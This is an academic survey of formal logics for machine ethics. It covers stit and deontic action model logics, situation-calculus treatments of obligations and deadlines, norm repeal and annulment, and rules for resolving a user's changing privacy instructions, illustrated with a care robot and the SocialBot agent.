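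Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2019), in *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts*, formalise the split between the objective and subjective "ought" in stit ("sees to it that") logic. Time branches into possible histories, each with a value, and an agent acts by restricting which histories can follow. One action dominates another if it is never worse and the two are not equivalent. An agent objectively ought to bring about whatever results from every one of its undominated actions in the actual situation. For the subjective "ought", one action dominates another only if it does at least as well in every situation that the agent cannot tell apart from the actual one.

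The logic is tested on Horty's puzzles about a hidden coin. An agent can bet on heads or tails, winning €10 for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one, or it can decline to bet and receive €5. The best action is to bet on whichever side the coin shows. Either way that is a bet, so the agent knows that it objectively ought to gamble, although it may end up with nothing. Subjectively, no action dominates any other, so the agent has no duty to gamble. If declining also pays €10, it dominates both bets, and the agent subjectively ought to decline.

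The miners' case has the structure of the first puzzle, with payoffs of 10, 0 and 9 in place of 10, 0 and 5. Blocking A is better than leaving both shafts open if the miners are in A and worse if they are in B, so neither action dominates the other. All three actions are therefore subjectively optimal, and the rescuers have no duty to leave both shafts open. Dominance does not take into account how much worse an outcome is or how likely it is, and the verdict in this case depends on both.

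Ramírez Abarca and Broersen's 2021 logic adds both. Each agent has probabilities, and it ought, relative to its beliefs, to bring about whatever results from every action with the highest expected value. At p = 0.5 the rescuers ought to block neither shaft. Ordinary conditional probability is undefined after an event of probability zero, so an agent that was certain of something could not update its beliefs on learning that it was wrong. The 2021 logic takes conditional probability as basic and defines it even for such events, so a robot that was certain of a fall can still learn that there was none.

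### Deontic action model logic

Cignarale (2026), in *From Actions to Obligations*, published in May, computes obligations from a comparison of simulated actions. Deontic action model logic represents an agent's uncertainty as a set of possible worlds. Every world has a number for how desirable it is, and every available action has a precondition. To simulate an action, the agent keeps the worlds that satisfy its precondition and averages their values:

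expected value of an action = (sum of the values of the remaining worlds the agent cannot tell apart) ÷ (number of those worlds)

The formula O(α | φ) means that the agent ought to do α under the condition φ. It is true if φ holds after α and no other available action has a higher expected value.

The miners example has six worlds, one for each combination of shaft (A or B) and number of survivors (10, 9 or 0). Blocking A keeps two worlds, one with the miners in A and ten survivors, the other with the miners in B and no survivors, so its value is 5. Blocking B also has a value of 5. Blocking neither shaft keeps the two worlds with nine survivors and has a value of 9, so the logic yields sentence 1.

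The logic handles sentence 2, "if the miners are in A, we ought to block A", less well. The natural translation is O(block A | A), which by definition requires blocking A to have the highest expected value on the agent's present information. It doesn't, because the condition has to be true after the action but doesn't change the information from which the agent computes the average. Sentence 2 is therefore false in the logic, whereas Kolodny and MacFarlane set out to explain how it can be true. A designer can get closer by simulating the discovery that the miners are in A as a separate action and then computing the obligation.

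In Cignarale's other example, new information changes which drug Alice ought to give a patient. The first drug almost always works, except in people with a certain allergy, for whom it is useless. The second works in 40% of cases, with or without the allergy. The patient has the allergy, and Bethany knows this but Alice does not. Given what Alice knows, the first drug has an expected value of 50 and the second 40, so she ought to give the first. Once Bethany tells her about the allergy, the values become 0 and 40, and she ought to give the second.

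The argument that Bethany ought to inform Alice is weaker. Bethany's expected value, computed before Alice chooses and over one world for each drug, is 20 whether or not she speaks, so speaking is only tied for best. The formula for her duty distinguishes speaking from staying silent only by the condition that Alice know about the allergy.

One of the axioms also seems wrong as printed. It makes O(α | ¬φ) equivalent to the precondition of α and the negation of O(α | φ). But O(α | φ) can be false because α is not the best action. If the miners are in A, O(block A | A) is false, and the axiom implies that we ought to block A on condition that the miners are not there. Requiring α to be a best action would repair the axiom, but Cignarale's proofs of soundness and completeness would need the same repair.

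The logic treats all worlds as equally likely, and adding probabilities is future work. A designer who is 95% sure that the miners are in A could represent that confidence by including nineteen copies of each A-world for every B-world. This is clumsy, but it puts blocking A above the threshold of 0.9.

### Should duty follow expected value?

Expected value gives a clear answer in the miners' case, but it seems a poor basis for all of a robot's duties. At p = 0.91, blocking A saves 9.1 miners on average and blocking neither saves 9. The rescuers would then have a duty to accept a 9% chance that all ten die in order to save an average of 0.1 more miners. It is hard to believe that they would do wrong by blocking neither and saving nine for certain. The duty would also change if a better estimate lowered p to 0.89, and few robots can estimate probabilities accurately enough to tell 0.89 from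 0.91.

Another weakness of deontic action model logic is how it handles ties. If it makes no difference whether the robot's status light is blue or green, both options have the highest expected value, so the robot ought to show blue and also ought to show green. Cignarale notes that several obligations can hold at once and does not address how to resolve conflicts, but here the robot has a free choice rather than a conflict. The 2021 stit logic avoids this result because an obligation has to follow from every best action. Both best actions turn the light on, but they don't share a colour, so the robot is obliged only to turn it on.

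Calculating expected value also requires a single scale for comparing outcomes. This is easy in the miners case because only lives are at stake. At the closed door, the designer would have to state how many minutes lying on the floor are as bad as one intrusion on privacy. Any answer implies that enough small intrusions outweigh a fall, which a strict priority for r2 rules out. The calculation also returns only the best action, without showing that privacy still counted against entering. To meet Ross's objection to utilitarianism, the values would have to include the wrong of breaking a promise as well as the good and harm that follow.

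Making duty relative to belief also doesn't help if the belief is careless. An anaesthetist who could have asked the patient when he last ate, and didn't bother, also did what was best given her beliefs. Her fault was not asking. Expected value can represent that fault if asking is one of the actions being compared. If the rescuers could find out where the miners are before placing the sandbags, they would save all ten instead of nine, so looking would be worth up to one life on average. A robot will compare looking with acting only if its designer has listed looking as an option.

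## Obligations that begin, persist and end

The care robot can check whether a door is closed by looking at it, but it cannot check a promise this way, because the promise was an earlier act that may have left no trace in the building. If at 8:30 the robot promises to bring a resident his medicine by nine, the promise creates a duty, and delivering the medicine discharges it. Most of the robot's actions in between do not affect the duty. A logic for such duties must specify which duties each action creates, which it ends and which it leaves in place.

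### Situations, fluents and the frame problem

John McCarthy introduced the situation calculus in 1963 as a language for reasoning about actions. A situation is a history of actions, not a snapshot of the world. S₀ is the situation before anything has happened, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from action a in situation s. The robot that has promised the medicine and then entered a room is in do(enter, do(promise, S₀)). A fluent takes a situation as an argument, so OnFloor(s) means that the resident is on the floor in s.

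The frame problem is that the designer has to state what each action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. Most actions leave almost everything unchanged, so 40 actions and 100 fluents could require nearly 4,000 statements such as "promising does not move the resident off the floor".

Raymond Reiter's solution, published in 1991, needs only one axiom for each fluent. Limarga, Song and colleagues, in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics* (2024), give its general form, called a successor state axiom:

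F(do(a, s)) ≡ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s))

Here ≡ means "if and only if", γ⁺ covers all the ways an action can make F true, and γ⁻ covers all the ways an action can make it false. The resident is on the floor after an event if the event was a fall, or if she was already on the floor and the event was not her getting up. Promises do not appear in the axiom, so they do not affect whether she is on the floor.

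A duty can have an axiom of the same form:

Owed(q, do(a, s)) ≡ creates(a, q, s) ∨ (Owed(q, s) ∧ ¬ends(a, q, s))

The robot's promise to bring the medicine creates a duty, which ends when the robot delivers the medicine or the resident tells it not to bother. Suppose the robot makes the promise, walks down the corridor and enters a room. To find out whether it still owes the medicine, a program works backwards through these actions. Entering the room and walking down the corridor neither create nor end the duty, so the program continues back to the promise, which created it. Reiter called this procedure regression. It suits an agent that derives its duties again when its information changes, because the agent only has to correct the history. If the robot learns that the resident declined the medicine at 8:40, it inserts that event into the history and finds that the duty has ended.

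### Adding what the robot knows

In 1993 Richard Scherl and Hector Levesque extended Reiter's solution to cover knowledge. They added a fluent K(s′, s), which holds if an agent in situation s considers s′ possible. The agent knows whatever is true in every situation it considers possible.

An ordinary action moves all these situations forward by one step. If the robot does not know whether the resident is on the floor and then walks to her door, it still does not know when it arrives. A sensing action also removes the situations that differ from the actual one in what the agent has sensed. If the robot looks in and she is on the floor, it keeps only the situations in which she is. As in van der Torre and Tan's semantics, a robot that wrongly "knew" of a fall would have no situations left after looking. Later versions rank situations by plausibility to avoid this.

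*Epistemic reasoning for machine ethics with situation calculus* (Pagnucco, Rajaratnam and colleagues, 2021) applies this theory to moral choices by self-driving cars and social robots. In one driving scenario, a car cannot stop in time for a pedestrian. It can go straight on, which will kill him, or swerve into a side road where, unknown to the car, two people are crossing. It can also look into the side road before it chooses. The theory treats looking like any other action, so a plan can include it.

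### Actions that create obligations

*Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus* (Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap, 2026) treats duties much as Scherl and Levesque treated knowledge. A fluent O(s′, s) holds when situation s′ is acceptable from the standpoint of s. "Ought" has the same ideal-worlds reading as in standard deontic logic, except that the set of acceptable situations changes as the agent acts. The important difference from sensing is that an agent who looks may learn either that the resident is on the floor or that they are not, whereas an obligation-producing action always makes the positive statement obligatory.

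In the paper's example, unlocking a door obliges the agent to get it locked again. Locking it ends that duty and creates another, to notify the manager, which ends when the agent does so. The main theorem has three parts:

- Creation: after an action that produces a duty to make F true, F is obligatory.
- Stoppage: if F was obligatory and is true after the action, F is no longer obligatory.
- Persistence: if F was obligatory and is still false after the action, F remains obligatory.

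Kalala and colleagues give a proof only for the second part of their theorem. The proof relies on the action not producing a duty, but the theorem does not state this condition. Without the condition, creation and stoppage contradict each other if an agent that already has a duty repeats the action that created it and F is true afterwards. Kalala and colleagues also extend regression to obligations. They leave violations, the duties that violations give rise to, and a working implementation for later.

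The theorem fits a promise to deliver medicine well, as long as nothing goes wrong. But a duty ends only when the required statement becomes true. If the resident says he no longer wants the medicine, the robot still has to bring it, by the third part of the theorem. The logic also has no priorities, so a fall cannot override the promise. It cannot represent a duty to keep a medicine drawer locked, because a duty to have the drawer locked ends as soon as it is locked.

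### Deadlines and duties to maintain something

Researchers distinguish achievement obligations, such as a duty to bring medicine by nine, which require something to be true at least once before a deadline, from maintenance obligations, such as a duty to keep the drawer locked, which require something to be true the whole time. The robot breaches the drawer duty if it opens the drawer at any moment, and locking it again does not undo the breach, although the duty continues. A single delivery fulfils the medicine duty, and nobody can establish a breach before nine unless delivery has become impossible.

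In *Specifying an Obligation Taxonomy in the Non-Markovian Situation Calculus*, Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap (2025) define both types and some finer distinctions. An achievement obligation is pre-emptive if the agent can fulfil it before it comes into force. If a nurse gave the resident his morning dose at 8:20, that should fulfil the obligation to give it, but a drink of water at 8:20 would not fulfil a promise to bring one with lunch. A perdurant obligation stays in force after its deadline, as an unpaid bill does.

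Whether the robot has missed a deadline depends on what has happened since the duty began, not just on the situation at nine. Kalala and colleagues therefore use a version of the situation calculus in which conditions and effects can refer to past situations (the "non-Markovian" of the title). Their definition of a maintenance obligation requires the statement to be both obligatory and true throughout the interval, which oddly implies that a duty the agent breaches was never a maintenance obligation. The printed formula for a breach places the breach at or before the start of the interval, presumably by mistake. Their correctness proofs cover only perdurant obligations and obligations that hold at a single moment. A designer would do better to follow the definitions given in words and to keep the duty separate from the test for compliance.

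### Scoring actions instead of storing duties

An agent can also assign penalty scores to its possible actions instead of storing a list of duties. *Dyadic Obligations over Complex Actions as Deontic Constraints in the Situation Calculus* (Claßen and Delgrande, 2020) does this for GOLOG, an agent programming language based on the situation calculus. A rule δ ⇒ γ means that an agent committed to doing δ ought to do γ. Actions can have aspects such as "gently", which the designer need not foresee when defining the action.

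Suppose a household robot ought not to move an antique vase, but if it does move the vase, it ought to do so gently. Leaving the vase alone has rank 0 because it complies with every rule. To rank the other actions, the agent sets aside each rule whose condition can be met without breaking any rule. This removes the ban on moving the vase but keeps the rule about gentleness, which applies only when the ban is broken. Moving the vase gently complies with the remaining rule and has rank 1, while moving it roughly breaks that rule and has rank 2.

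The ranks add up over time. Claßen and Delgrande prove that, under certain conditions, a designer can translate the rules into ordinary successor state axioms for a fluent that records the running total. A standard planner can then search for the plan with the lowest total without using deontic logic. Claßen and Delgrande also distinguish the rules, which correspond to prima facie duties, from what the agent ought to do all things considered, which depends on the ranking of the situations it can reach.

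The way the method ranks rules causes faults. It prohibits exceptions, as a single ranking of worlds does, and Claßen and Delgrande acknowledge this for an example about eating pizza with one's hands. Their treatment of Chisholm's neighbours has another fault, which they don't discuss. A man who forgot to tell the neighbours does no better by going to help than by staying at home, because every sequence that begins with anything other than telling has rank 1. Telling them and then helping has rank 0, and telling them and not helping has rank 2.

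The larger difficulty for the robot's promise is that these rules are standing constraints, so a rule that the robot ought to bring the medicine would apply again after the medicine had been delivered. The designer could make the rule depend on a fluent such as "promised and not yet delivered", which the language allows. But the translation assumes that ranks do not depend on the situation, which is guaranteed if the rules mention no fluents. The framework also leaves out what the agent believes and whether an action is possible, and its rules cover only single actions or two actions in a row.

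A 2021 follow-up by Claßen and Delgrande, *Towards a Temporal Account of Contrary-to-Duty Constraints over Complex Actions*, relaxes the last restriction by adding the operators "within k steps, eventually" and "for k steps, always", which correspond to achievement and maintenance. Each step is an action, not a fixed length of time. A trip down the corridor may be one action for one robot and forty for another, so "within ten steps" is a poor substitute for "by nine". Claßen and Delgrande leave real-time deadlines for future work.

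Raynaldio Limarga, Maurice Pagnucco and colleagues evaluate whole plans. Their paper *Non-monotonic Reasoning for Machine Ethics with Situation Calculus* (2020) implements a consequentialist and a duty-based approach in answer-set programming. They report that the two approaches give appropriately different answers in scenarios with cars and social robots. The 2021 system added knowledge and sensing.

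In their 2024 paper, Limarga and colleagues treat five consequentialist principles as filters that select the permissible plans from a given set. One keeps the plans with the best outcome, and another keeps those that leave things better than before. Of the other three, one excludes plans that cause avoidable harm, one excludes plans that fail to remove it, and one excludes plans that do either. They establish which of fifteen formal properties each principle has. One property that all five share is that plans with the same final state get the same verdict. Bringing the medicine at 8:55 and bringing it at 9:30 both end with the medicine delivered, so both plans get the same verdict unless the designer adds a fluent that records lateness. They leave duty-based principles and uncertainty to future work.

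A filter can also rule out every plan. In the paper's example, a robot in a burning building can put out the fire, evacuate the staff or call the fire service. If it does not evacuate the staff first, they get hurt, and if it does not put out the fire first, the damage grows. When injury and damage count equally as harms, the strictest principle permits no plan, because every plan leaves a harm that another plan would have avoided. Ranking safety above property in the best-outcome test solves this, and the robot should then evacuate the staff before putting out the fire.

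### Persistence as a default

Temporal defeasible logic, which Guido Governatori, Antonino Rotolo and others developed, attaches times to the rules and conclusions of defeasible logic. Some conclusions hold only at the moment when their rule applies. Persistent conclusions carry over to the next moment unless an undefeated rule against them applies then, so the designer need not list every action that leaves a duty unchanged. A rule "promised at t ⇒ ought to deliver, from t on" creates the duty, and a defeater that applies on delivery ends it. A separate rule records a breach if nothing has been delivered by nine o'clock. For the drawer, the corresponding rule records a breach whenever the drawer is open.

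Interrupting a duty that persists from one moment to the next can end it permanently. Suppose the designer lets the alarm block the duty to deliver. At 8:50 the robot can no longer derive that duty, so at 8:51 there is nothing to persist, and the duty does not return when the emergency ends. The duty to stay out of the room does return, because r1 depends on the door, which is still closed, whereas the rule about the promise depends on an event at 8:30 that will not happen again. A safer design lets the promise persist and lets the alarm affect only what the robot ought to do now.

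### Medicine by nine

The robot promises at 8:30 to bring the medicine by nine, and has to keep it in a locked drawer until then. At 8:50, the alarm sounds as the robot passes the closed door. The other resident is six minutes away, and the designer has ranked responding to a fall above keeping a promise. In one version, the resident who fell soon gets up, and in the other she needs help for a quarter of an hour.

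| Time | Event | Medicine | Fallen resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:30 | Promise | Owed by nine | No duty yet |
| 8:50 | Alarm | Still owed, trip suspended | Enter |
| 8:53, version 1 | She gets up | Trip resumes, arrives 8:59 | Duty lapses |
| 9:00, version 2 | She is still down | Deadline missed, still owed | Stay and help |
| 9:05, version 2 | A nurse gets her up | Deliver now, arrives 9:11 | Duty lapses |

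The robot owes the medicine in every row of the table under the axiom for duties, because neither the alarm nor the robot's entry delivers the medicine or releases the robot from its promise. The alarm suspends only the trip. The duty to enter ends as soon as the resident is on her feet, because its condition is then false. The duty to keep the drawer locked persists throughout, because the robot can help someone off the floor with the drawer shut.

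Until 8:54 the two duties do not conflict, because the robot can help first and still arrive on time. If the alarm cancelled the promise, the on-time delivery in version 1 would be lost for no reason. From 8:54 on, the robot can't do both, and responding to the fall takes priority. The late delivery in version 2 is then an exception, not a violation.

Whether the robot must still deliver the medicine after nine depends on how the designer wrote the duty. If it was an achievement duty that expires at its deadline, the robot has no duty to deliver at 9:05, and the resident goes without his medicine. Adding late delivery as compensation, in a chain "deliver by nine ⊗ deliver late", does not solve this, because compensation is required only after a violation. The robot would have to deliver late if it had dawdled, but not if it had been helping someone, which excuses the delay. A perdurant duty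 gives the right result because it continues past the deadline whether or not the robot had an excuse. If the medicine is unsafe after ten, the designer can end the duty then and add another to call a nurse.

The robot could also have delivered the medicine at 8:40. A deadline permits an agent to wait until the last moment, so the robot breached no duty by waiting until 8:50, but when the alarm came it had only four minutes to spare. A designer who expects interruptions should set the robot an earlier deadline than the one promised to the resident. The robot could also have asked a nurse at 8:50 to deliver the medicine. The nurse's delivery would fulfil the duty if the duty requires only that the resident gets his medicine, but not if it requires the robot to bring it.

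### Events the designer left out

The "if and only if" in a successor state axiom solves the frame problem, but the axiom is correct only if the designer has listed every action that can make the fluent true or false. It is easy to miss one, even in a small example. The door example in the 2026 paper has five actions, but under the axiom as printed, only pressing a button makes a locked door stop being locked. The door therefore still counts as locked after the agent unlocks it. Unlocking the door also creates a duty to have it locked. Because the axiom omits the effect of unlocking, by the stoppage theorem that duty ends with the agent's next step, even if the step is to walk away.

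Exogenous events, which the agent does not cause, make the assumption harder to maintain. The situation calculus can treat a fall or a nurse's delivery as an action by somebody or something else. The axioms then work as before, provided the robot learns of the event. Suppose that in version 2 a nurse notices at 8:55 that the robot is busy and gives the other resident his medicine. If nobody tells the robot, its history lacks that event, so it concludes that it still owes him the medicine and gives him a second dose at 9:11.

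With Scherl and Levesque's fluent K, the robot could consider it possible that a nurse had already visited. It would then know that it might not owe the medicine and could ask before handing it over. But ten events that may or may not have happened give more than a thousand possible histories, even ignoring their order. Ranking histories by how many abnormal events they contain helps the robot decide which to take seriously.

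None of this helps with an event for which the designer has no symbol, such as a pharmacist's recall of the drug. The robot cannot represent the recall, so the axiom still implies that it owes the medicine. If somebody enters "the medicine is no longer owed" as a fact, it contradicts the axioms. Temporal defeasible logic handles this better, because persistence is only a default that a contrary fact can override, but somebody must still supply that fact. A rule that the robot must confirm with the staff before acting on an old duty would catch both the recall and the second dose. It would add a short delay, but the designer wouldn't have to foresee why the duty might have ended.

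## Changing the norms while the agent runs

Staff can tell the care robot about a drug recall by entering a fact or a norm. If they enter "the tablets in the drawer belong to a recalled batch", they add to what the robot believes about the world, and its existing rules determine what follows. If they enter "do not hand out tablets from this batch", they change the rules. Somebody can check the fact by reading the packet, but this could not show the norm to be false, even though the norm may be unwise or come from somebody with no authority to issue it.

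Definitions fall between the two. Suppose the home decides that a resident sitting on the floor counts as having fallen. Nothing has happened to any resident, and r2 is worded as before, but the robot now ought to enter in more cases. In their survey *Normative Change*, Maranhão, Casini and colleagues (2022) describe how far such effects can spread in law. Treating software as a literary work brought it under copyright but also gave programmers an author's right to withdraw a work from distribution. Several countries then had to remove that right separately. A designer who edits a belief rule should therefore check every obligation rule that depends on it.

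### Belief revision applied to rules

In AGM theory, contraction is the operation by which an agent gives up a belief without adopting its opposite. Repealing a norm looks similar. According to Maranhão and colleagues, AGM theory was the first formal model of norm change. *AGM Contraction and Revision of Rules* (Boella, Pigozzi and van der Torre, 2016) adapts the theory by replacing the sentences in a belief set with pairs of a condition and a consequence.

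The AGM postulates don't determine which belief an agent should give up, and the same problem arises with norms. In an example from the survey, one rule makes Brasilia the capital of Brazil and another requires the federal administration to be in the capital. A new rule then requires the administration to be in Rio de Janeiro. This contradicts the two old rules together, though neither alone, so at least one of them must be removed. Removing the first leaves no rule that names a capital, while removing the second means that a budget rule giving the capital money for government offices would pay Brasilia, the wrong city. Maranhão and colleagues want a logic to show all the possible outcomes, so that lawyers can argue for one. A designer could instead use priorities to rank the new rule above the old requirement without deleting either, but the money would still go to Brasilia.

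In the two-part paper *Changing Legal Systems* (2008), Governatori and Rotolo tried to repeal rules in defeasible logic by contraction. Their first method computes everything that follows from a theory, removes the unwanted conclusion, and builds a new theory that yields the rest. Suppose the law taxes people with a high income at the top rate, and Nino has a high income. If we remove the conclusion that he has a high income, we mean only to correct the evidence, but the method changes the law. The new theory consists of a single rule, that people pay the top rate whatever they earn.

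The method also removes too much. Suppose one rule obliges the robot to enter if there is a fall, a second obliges it to alert the staff if it has a duty to enter, and a third obliges it to alert the staff if there is a fall. If the home annuls the first rule, the duty to alert the staff should remain because of the third. The method removes that duty too, because it subtracts everything that would follow from the annulled conclusion.

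The AGM postulate that contraction never adds conclusions has to be dropped in any case. If the staff repeal r2 at t1, nothing opposes r1 any longer, and the robot acquires a duty to stay out. Governatori and Rotolo note that the same thing happens in every sceptical non-monotonic logic.

Methods that change the rules themselves do better. One adds a defeater that blocks only the annulled rule, so other rules can still establish the same conclusion. Another deletes the rule. Both work when a repeal is meant to remove all of a rule's effects, but many repeals are meant to leave some in place. Rotolo (2010), in *Retroactive Legal Changes and Revision Theory in Defeasible Logic*, later softened the negative verdict and argued that, under some restrictions, directly revising the rules captures significant aspects of legal change.

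### Repeal from now on, annulment from the start

Lawyers distinguish two ways of removing a norm. Abrogation usually works *ex nunc*, "from now on", and leaves earlier effects in place. Annulment works *ex tunc*, "from then on", and cancels the norm's effects from the start. (Usage varies. Maranhão and colleagues use "abrogation" for the removal of a whole statute, and they note that a court can annul a rule with effect from either date.)

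The distinction between repeal and annulment matters for a robot that derives its duties again whenever its information changes. Suppose that at 8:30 the robot promises to bring the medicine, under a rule by which promises create duties. At 8:40 the staff delete the rule. At 8:45 the robot receives an unrelated fact and derives its duties again. No rule now links the promise to a duty, so it drops the delivery. The staff wanted only to prevent new promises, but a robot that uses only its current rules treats every repeal as an annulment. Dropping the delivery would be right only if the rule had been invalid from the start, for example because an intruder had installed it.

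Sometimes a repeal should preserve some past effects but not others. In an example from Governatori and Rotolo, a norm in force in 2006 classes people with an income below 5,000 euros as needy, and needy people may live in a council house free of charge. In 2007 the legislature repeals the first norm, lowers the limit to 3,000 euros and gives needy people medical aid. Jurists may want someone with an income of 4,000 euros to keep the house, but they won't want her to keep the label "needy", because it would also entitle her to the medical aid.

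The care robot can face the same problem. It goes through a closed door when there is no alarm, so it has violated r1 and ought to leave at once. While it is still in the room, the resident tells the staff that it may come in whenever it likes, and they repeal r1. If the repeal leaves all of r1's past effects in place, the robot has to leave a room where it is welcome. If the repeal cancels them all, the robot's log no longer shows a violation. The sensible result is that the violation stays on record and the duty to leave lapses, but the designer has to specify this.

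In the second part of *Changing Legal Systems*, Governatori and Rotolo handle such cases with temporal defeasible logic and two timelines. One timeline orders the versions of the law, and the other, inside each version, sets when each rule is in force. A retroactive amendment changes the rules for last year in today's version but leaves last year's version as it was.

Their tax example shows why both timelines are necessary. From 1 January, a rule sets a top rate of 50% for people whose taxable income has passed $100,000 by the end of the month. An employee passes the threshold on 4 January. If she files her return on 20 January, her rate is 50%. On 15 February an amendment lowers the rate to 30%, and if she files after that, she pays 30%. Her income is the same in both cases, but her rate depends on the version of the law at the time she files. A robot therefore needs to record when each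 rule applies and when somebody entered it, just as it needs two times for each belief.

Amendments in this logic are rules. A meta-rule has another rule as its conclusion, so it can set the conditions under which a norm comes into force or ceases to exist. Abrogating a rule makes it ineffective from a given moment, but conclusions already derived can carry over into the next version. Annulling a rule also requires tracing what depended on it. In the worked example, one rule leads from a to b, a second from b and c to d, a third from d to e, and a fourth from f to e. If the first rule is annulled, b and d disappear, but e remains because the fourth rule supports it independently. Governatori and Rotolo (2015), in *Logics for Legal Dynamics*, also apply this kind of logic to exceptions and changes of wording.

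### A user's successive instructions

People seldom tell a personal assistant that they are withdrawing an earlier instruction. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, May 2026) gives the example of a hypothetical user, Karli, who tells an AI agent, "Do not share my medical records." After her wedding she adds, "You may tell my husband what prescriptions I'm taking." When she has children she says, "You must share my health conditions with my children." The agent has to work out from these instructions what she now wants.

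Their program stores each instruction with a time stamp, a context in which it is active, a type of behaviour, and a verdict of obligatory, optional or impermissible. It never deletes or rewrites an instruction. When the agent considers an act, the program uses the whole list to derive whether Karli currently regards that act as permissible. Olson and colleagues call the result an estimate, because she may be happy for her mother to know about her prescriptions but not have said so.

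The agent consults the norms only after it has formed a plan to share something, and it carries out the plan only if sharing is permissible. The check treats an obligation to share as a permission. An agent that never told the children anything would therefore never fail a check, even though Karli said it must tell them.

The program needs a default for acts that Karli has not mentioned, and there are two options:

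- *Prohibitive closure*: an act is impermissible unless the agent can derive that it is permissible.
- *Permissive closure*: an act is permissible unless the agent can derive that it is impermissible.

An agent under prohibitive closure acts only on strong permission, while one under permissive closure also acts on weak permission. Olson and colleagues recommend prohibitive closure for sensitive acts such as sharing personal information, and permissive closure for simple ones such as walking.

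Under prohibitive closure, an act is permissible if an active permission covers it and no prohibition defeats that permission. A prohibition active in the same context defeats the permission in either of two cases:

1. Karli stated the prohibition later, and it covers everything the permission covers.
2. The prohibition covers the act in question but not everything the permission covers. The order doesn't matter.

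The paper's examples, which all use Karli's instructions, illustrate the possible combinations.

| One instruction | Another instruction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not share my medical records | *Later:* you may tell my husband my prescriptions | He may learn her prescriptions, and everything else stays private |
| You must share my health conditions with my children | *Later:* do not share my medical records | The agent may share nothing |
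| You may share my medical records | *Earlier or later:* do not tell my husband my prescriptions | The agent may share anything except her prescriptions with him |
| You may share my medical records | *Earlier or later:* do not upset my husband | The agent may share them unless doing so upsets him |

In the first row, the prohibition came before the permission, so the first case doesn't apply. The prohibition also covers everything the permission covers, so the second case doesn't apply either. The permission therefore creates an exception to the prohibition. In the last row, the two instructions overlap only partly, since most disclosures upset nobody and many things other than disclosures could upset him. The prohibition prevails where they overlap.

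These rules make it easier to forbid than to permit. Karli can cancel every permission with one broad prohibition, but a broad permission does not lift her narrower prohibitions. If she once forbade the agent to tell her husband about her prescriptions, it cannot tell him until she permits that particular disclosure. This seems right for privacy, because she can correct an unnecessary refusal with another instruction but cannot take back a disclosure.

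It is less safe when withholding information does harm. Suppose Karli says that in an emergency the agent may share her medical records with paramedics, and a year later, annoyed by an insurer, she says again, "Do not share my medical records." The calculus compares only the two behaviours, so the narrower context of her permission has no effect. The later prohibition covers any sharing of records, so the agent will refuse the paramedics too, which she probably didn't intend.

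Under permissive closure, a prohibition is defeated only by a later permission for something that the prohibition wholly covers. The printed rule omits the condition that the permission must also cover the act in question. Read literally, the rule would let permission to tell the husband about the prescriptions defeat the entire prohibition, so the agent could tell anybody anything. The omission is presumably a mistake, since Olson and colleagues claim essentially the same results for both defaults.

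### Does the more specific norm prevail?

Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024), in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, argued that the familiar principle "the more specific norm prevails" is misleading. Suppose your sister says that you must cook on Monday and that you cannot cook vegetables in the morning. Any dish fulfils the duty to cook, so the two norms don't conflict, and the ban on vegetables applies regardless of the order in which she stated them. When two norms do conflict, the later one prevails. If she says that you must help cook vegetables and then that you cannot cook vegetables, you must not help.

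The calculus assumes that the later norm ought to prevail, so the proofs do not show it. Its rules allow one instruction to defeat another only if it came at the same time or later. The 2026 calculus also weakens the claim about specificity. In that calculus, permission to share medical records covers prescriptions, so it conflicts with a ban on telling the husband about prescriptions. The ban prevails whichever instruction came first. If the later instruction always won, the agent would follow the permission when it came after the ban.

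The older calculus's one advantage is that it attaches a time to every derived belief. It can therefore establish whether Karli permitted a disclosure when the agent made it, even if she has since forbidden such disclosures. In both calculi, changes apply only from the time they are made, so neither can represent an annulment, such as Karli explaining that she gave a permission under sedation and it should never have counted.

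### SocialBot

Olson and colleagues tested the 2026 rules with SocialBot, a dialogue agent that people use through Microsoft Teams. Users tell it which foods, drinks and academic topics they like and who may know. Medical records appear only in the theoretical part of the paper. When somebody asks what another user likes, SocialBot's planner checks whether that user lets the person asking know. If not, SocialBot replies that it can't say.

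The test used 1,536 synthetic dialogues covering every combination of conflict, preference and question in this small domain. In each dialogue, one user states two preferences and two privacy norms, and another user asks a question. SocialBot replied correctly every time. Olson and colleagues correctly calculate that guessing among five possible replies would almost never achieve this score, but that comparison is of little use for judging a program that follows fixed rules.

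They supplied the correct replies themselves, and some are debatable. In one dialogue, Plato likes juice and soda. He tells SocialBot not to share his drink preferences with Socrates, then says it may share his preferences about juice. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the supposedly correct reply is that SocialBot can't say, because the instructions only partly overlap and the prohibition takes precedence. But someone who gave these instructions in a row might well mean that SocialBot could tell Socrates about the juice. The perfect score is good evidence that the program interprets the test sentences and applies the rules correctly. Testing whether the rules match what people mean requires conversations with real users, which Olson and colleagues are collecting.

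The test also covers only one type of action, sharing preferences, and two norms at a time from one person. The method assumes the agent knows how categories are related. Suppose Karli permits the agent to share what she has told it but not her medical records. If the agent doesn't know that a list of allergies is a medical record, it will share the list.

### Guards that switch values with the context

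In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen et al., 2021), the designer specifies in advance how an agent's values change with its circumstances. Each context has a guard, which is a logical formula that is true in that context, and an update to the agent's ethical encoding, such as its goals or the values it gives to outcomes.

The first example is a smart home that decides whether to switch off a light. Having the light off is worth 1, because it saves electricity. Poor visibility is worth −10 during the day and in the evening, and 0 at night, when people are asleep. In the evening, switching off scores 1 − 10 = −9, so the light stays on. At night it scores 1, so the light goes off. Switching off also scores 1 during the day, because people can see without the light.

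Dennis and colleagues built this idea into an agent called JUNO, which contains an existing ethical reasoner, HERA. In each cycle, JUNO updates its beliefs from its sensors, resets its values to their defaults, and applies every update whose guard is true. HERA then determines which actions are permissible, and JUNO performs one of them. Because every cycle starts from the defaults, no value from an earlier context can carry over by mistake.

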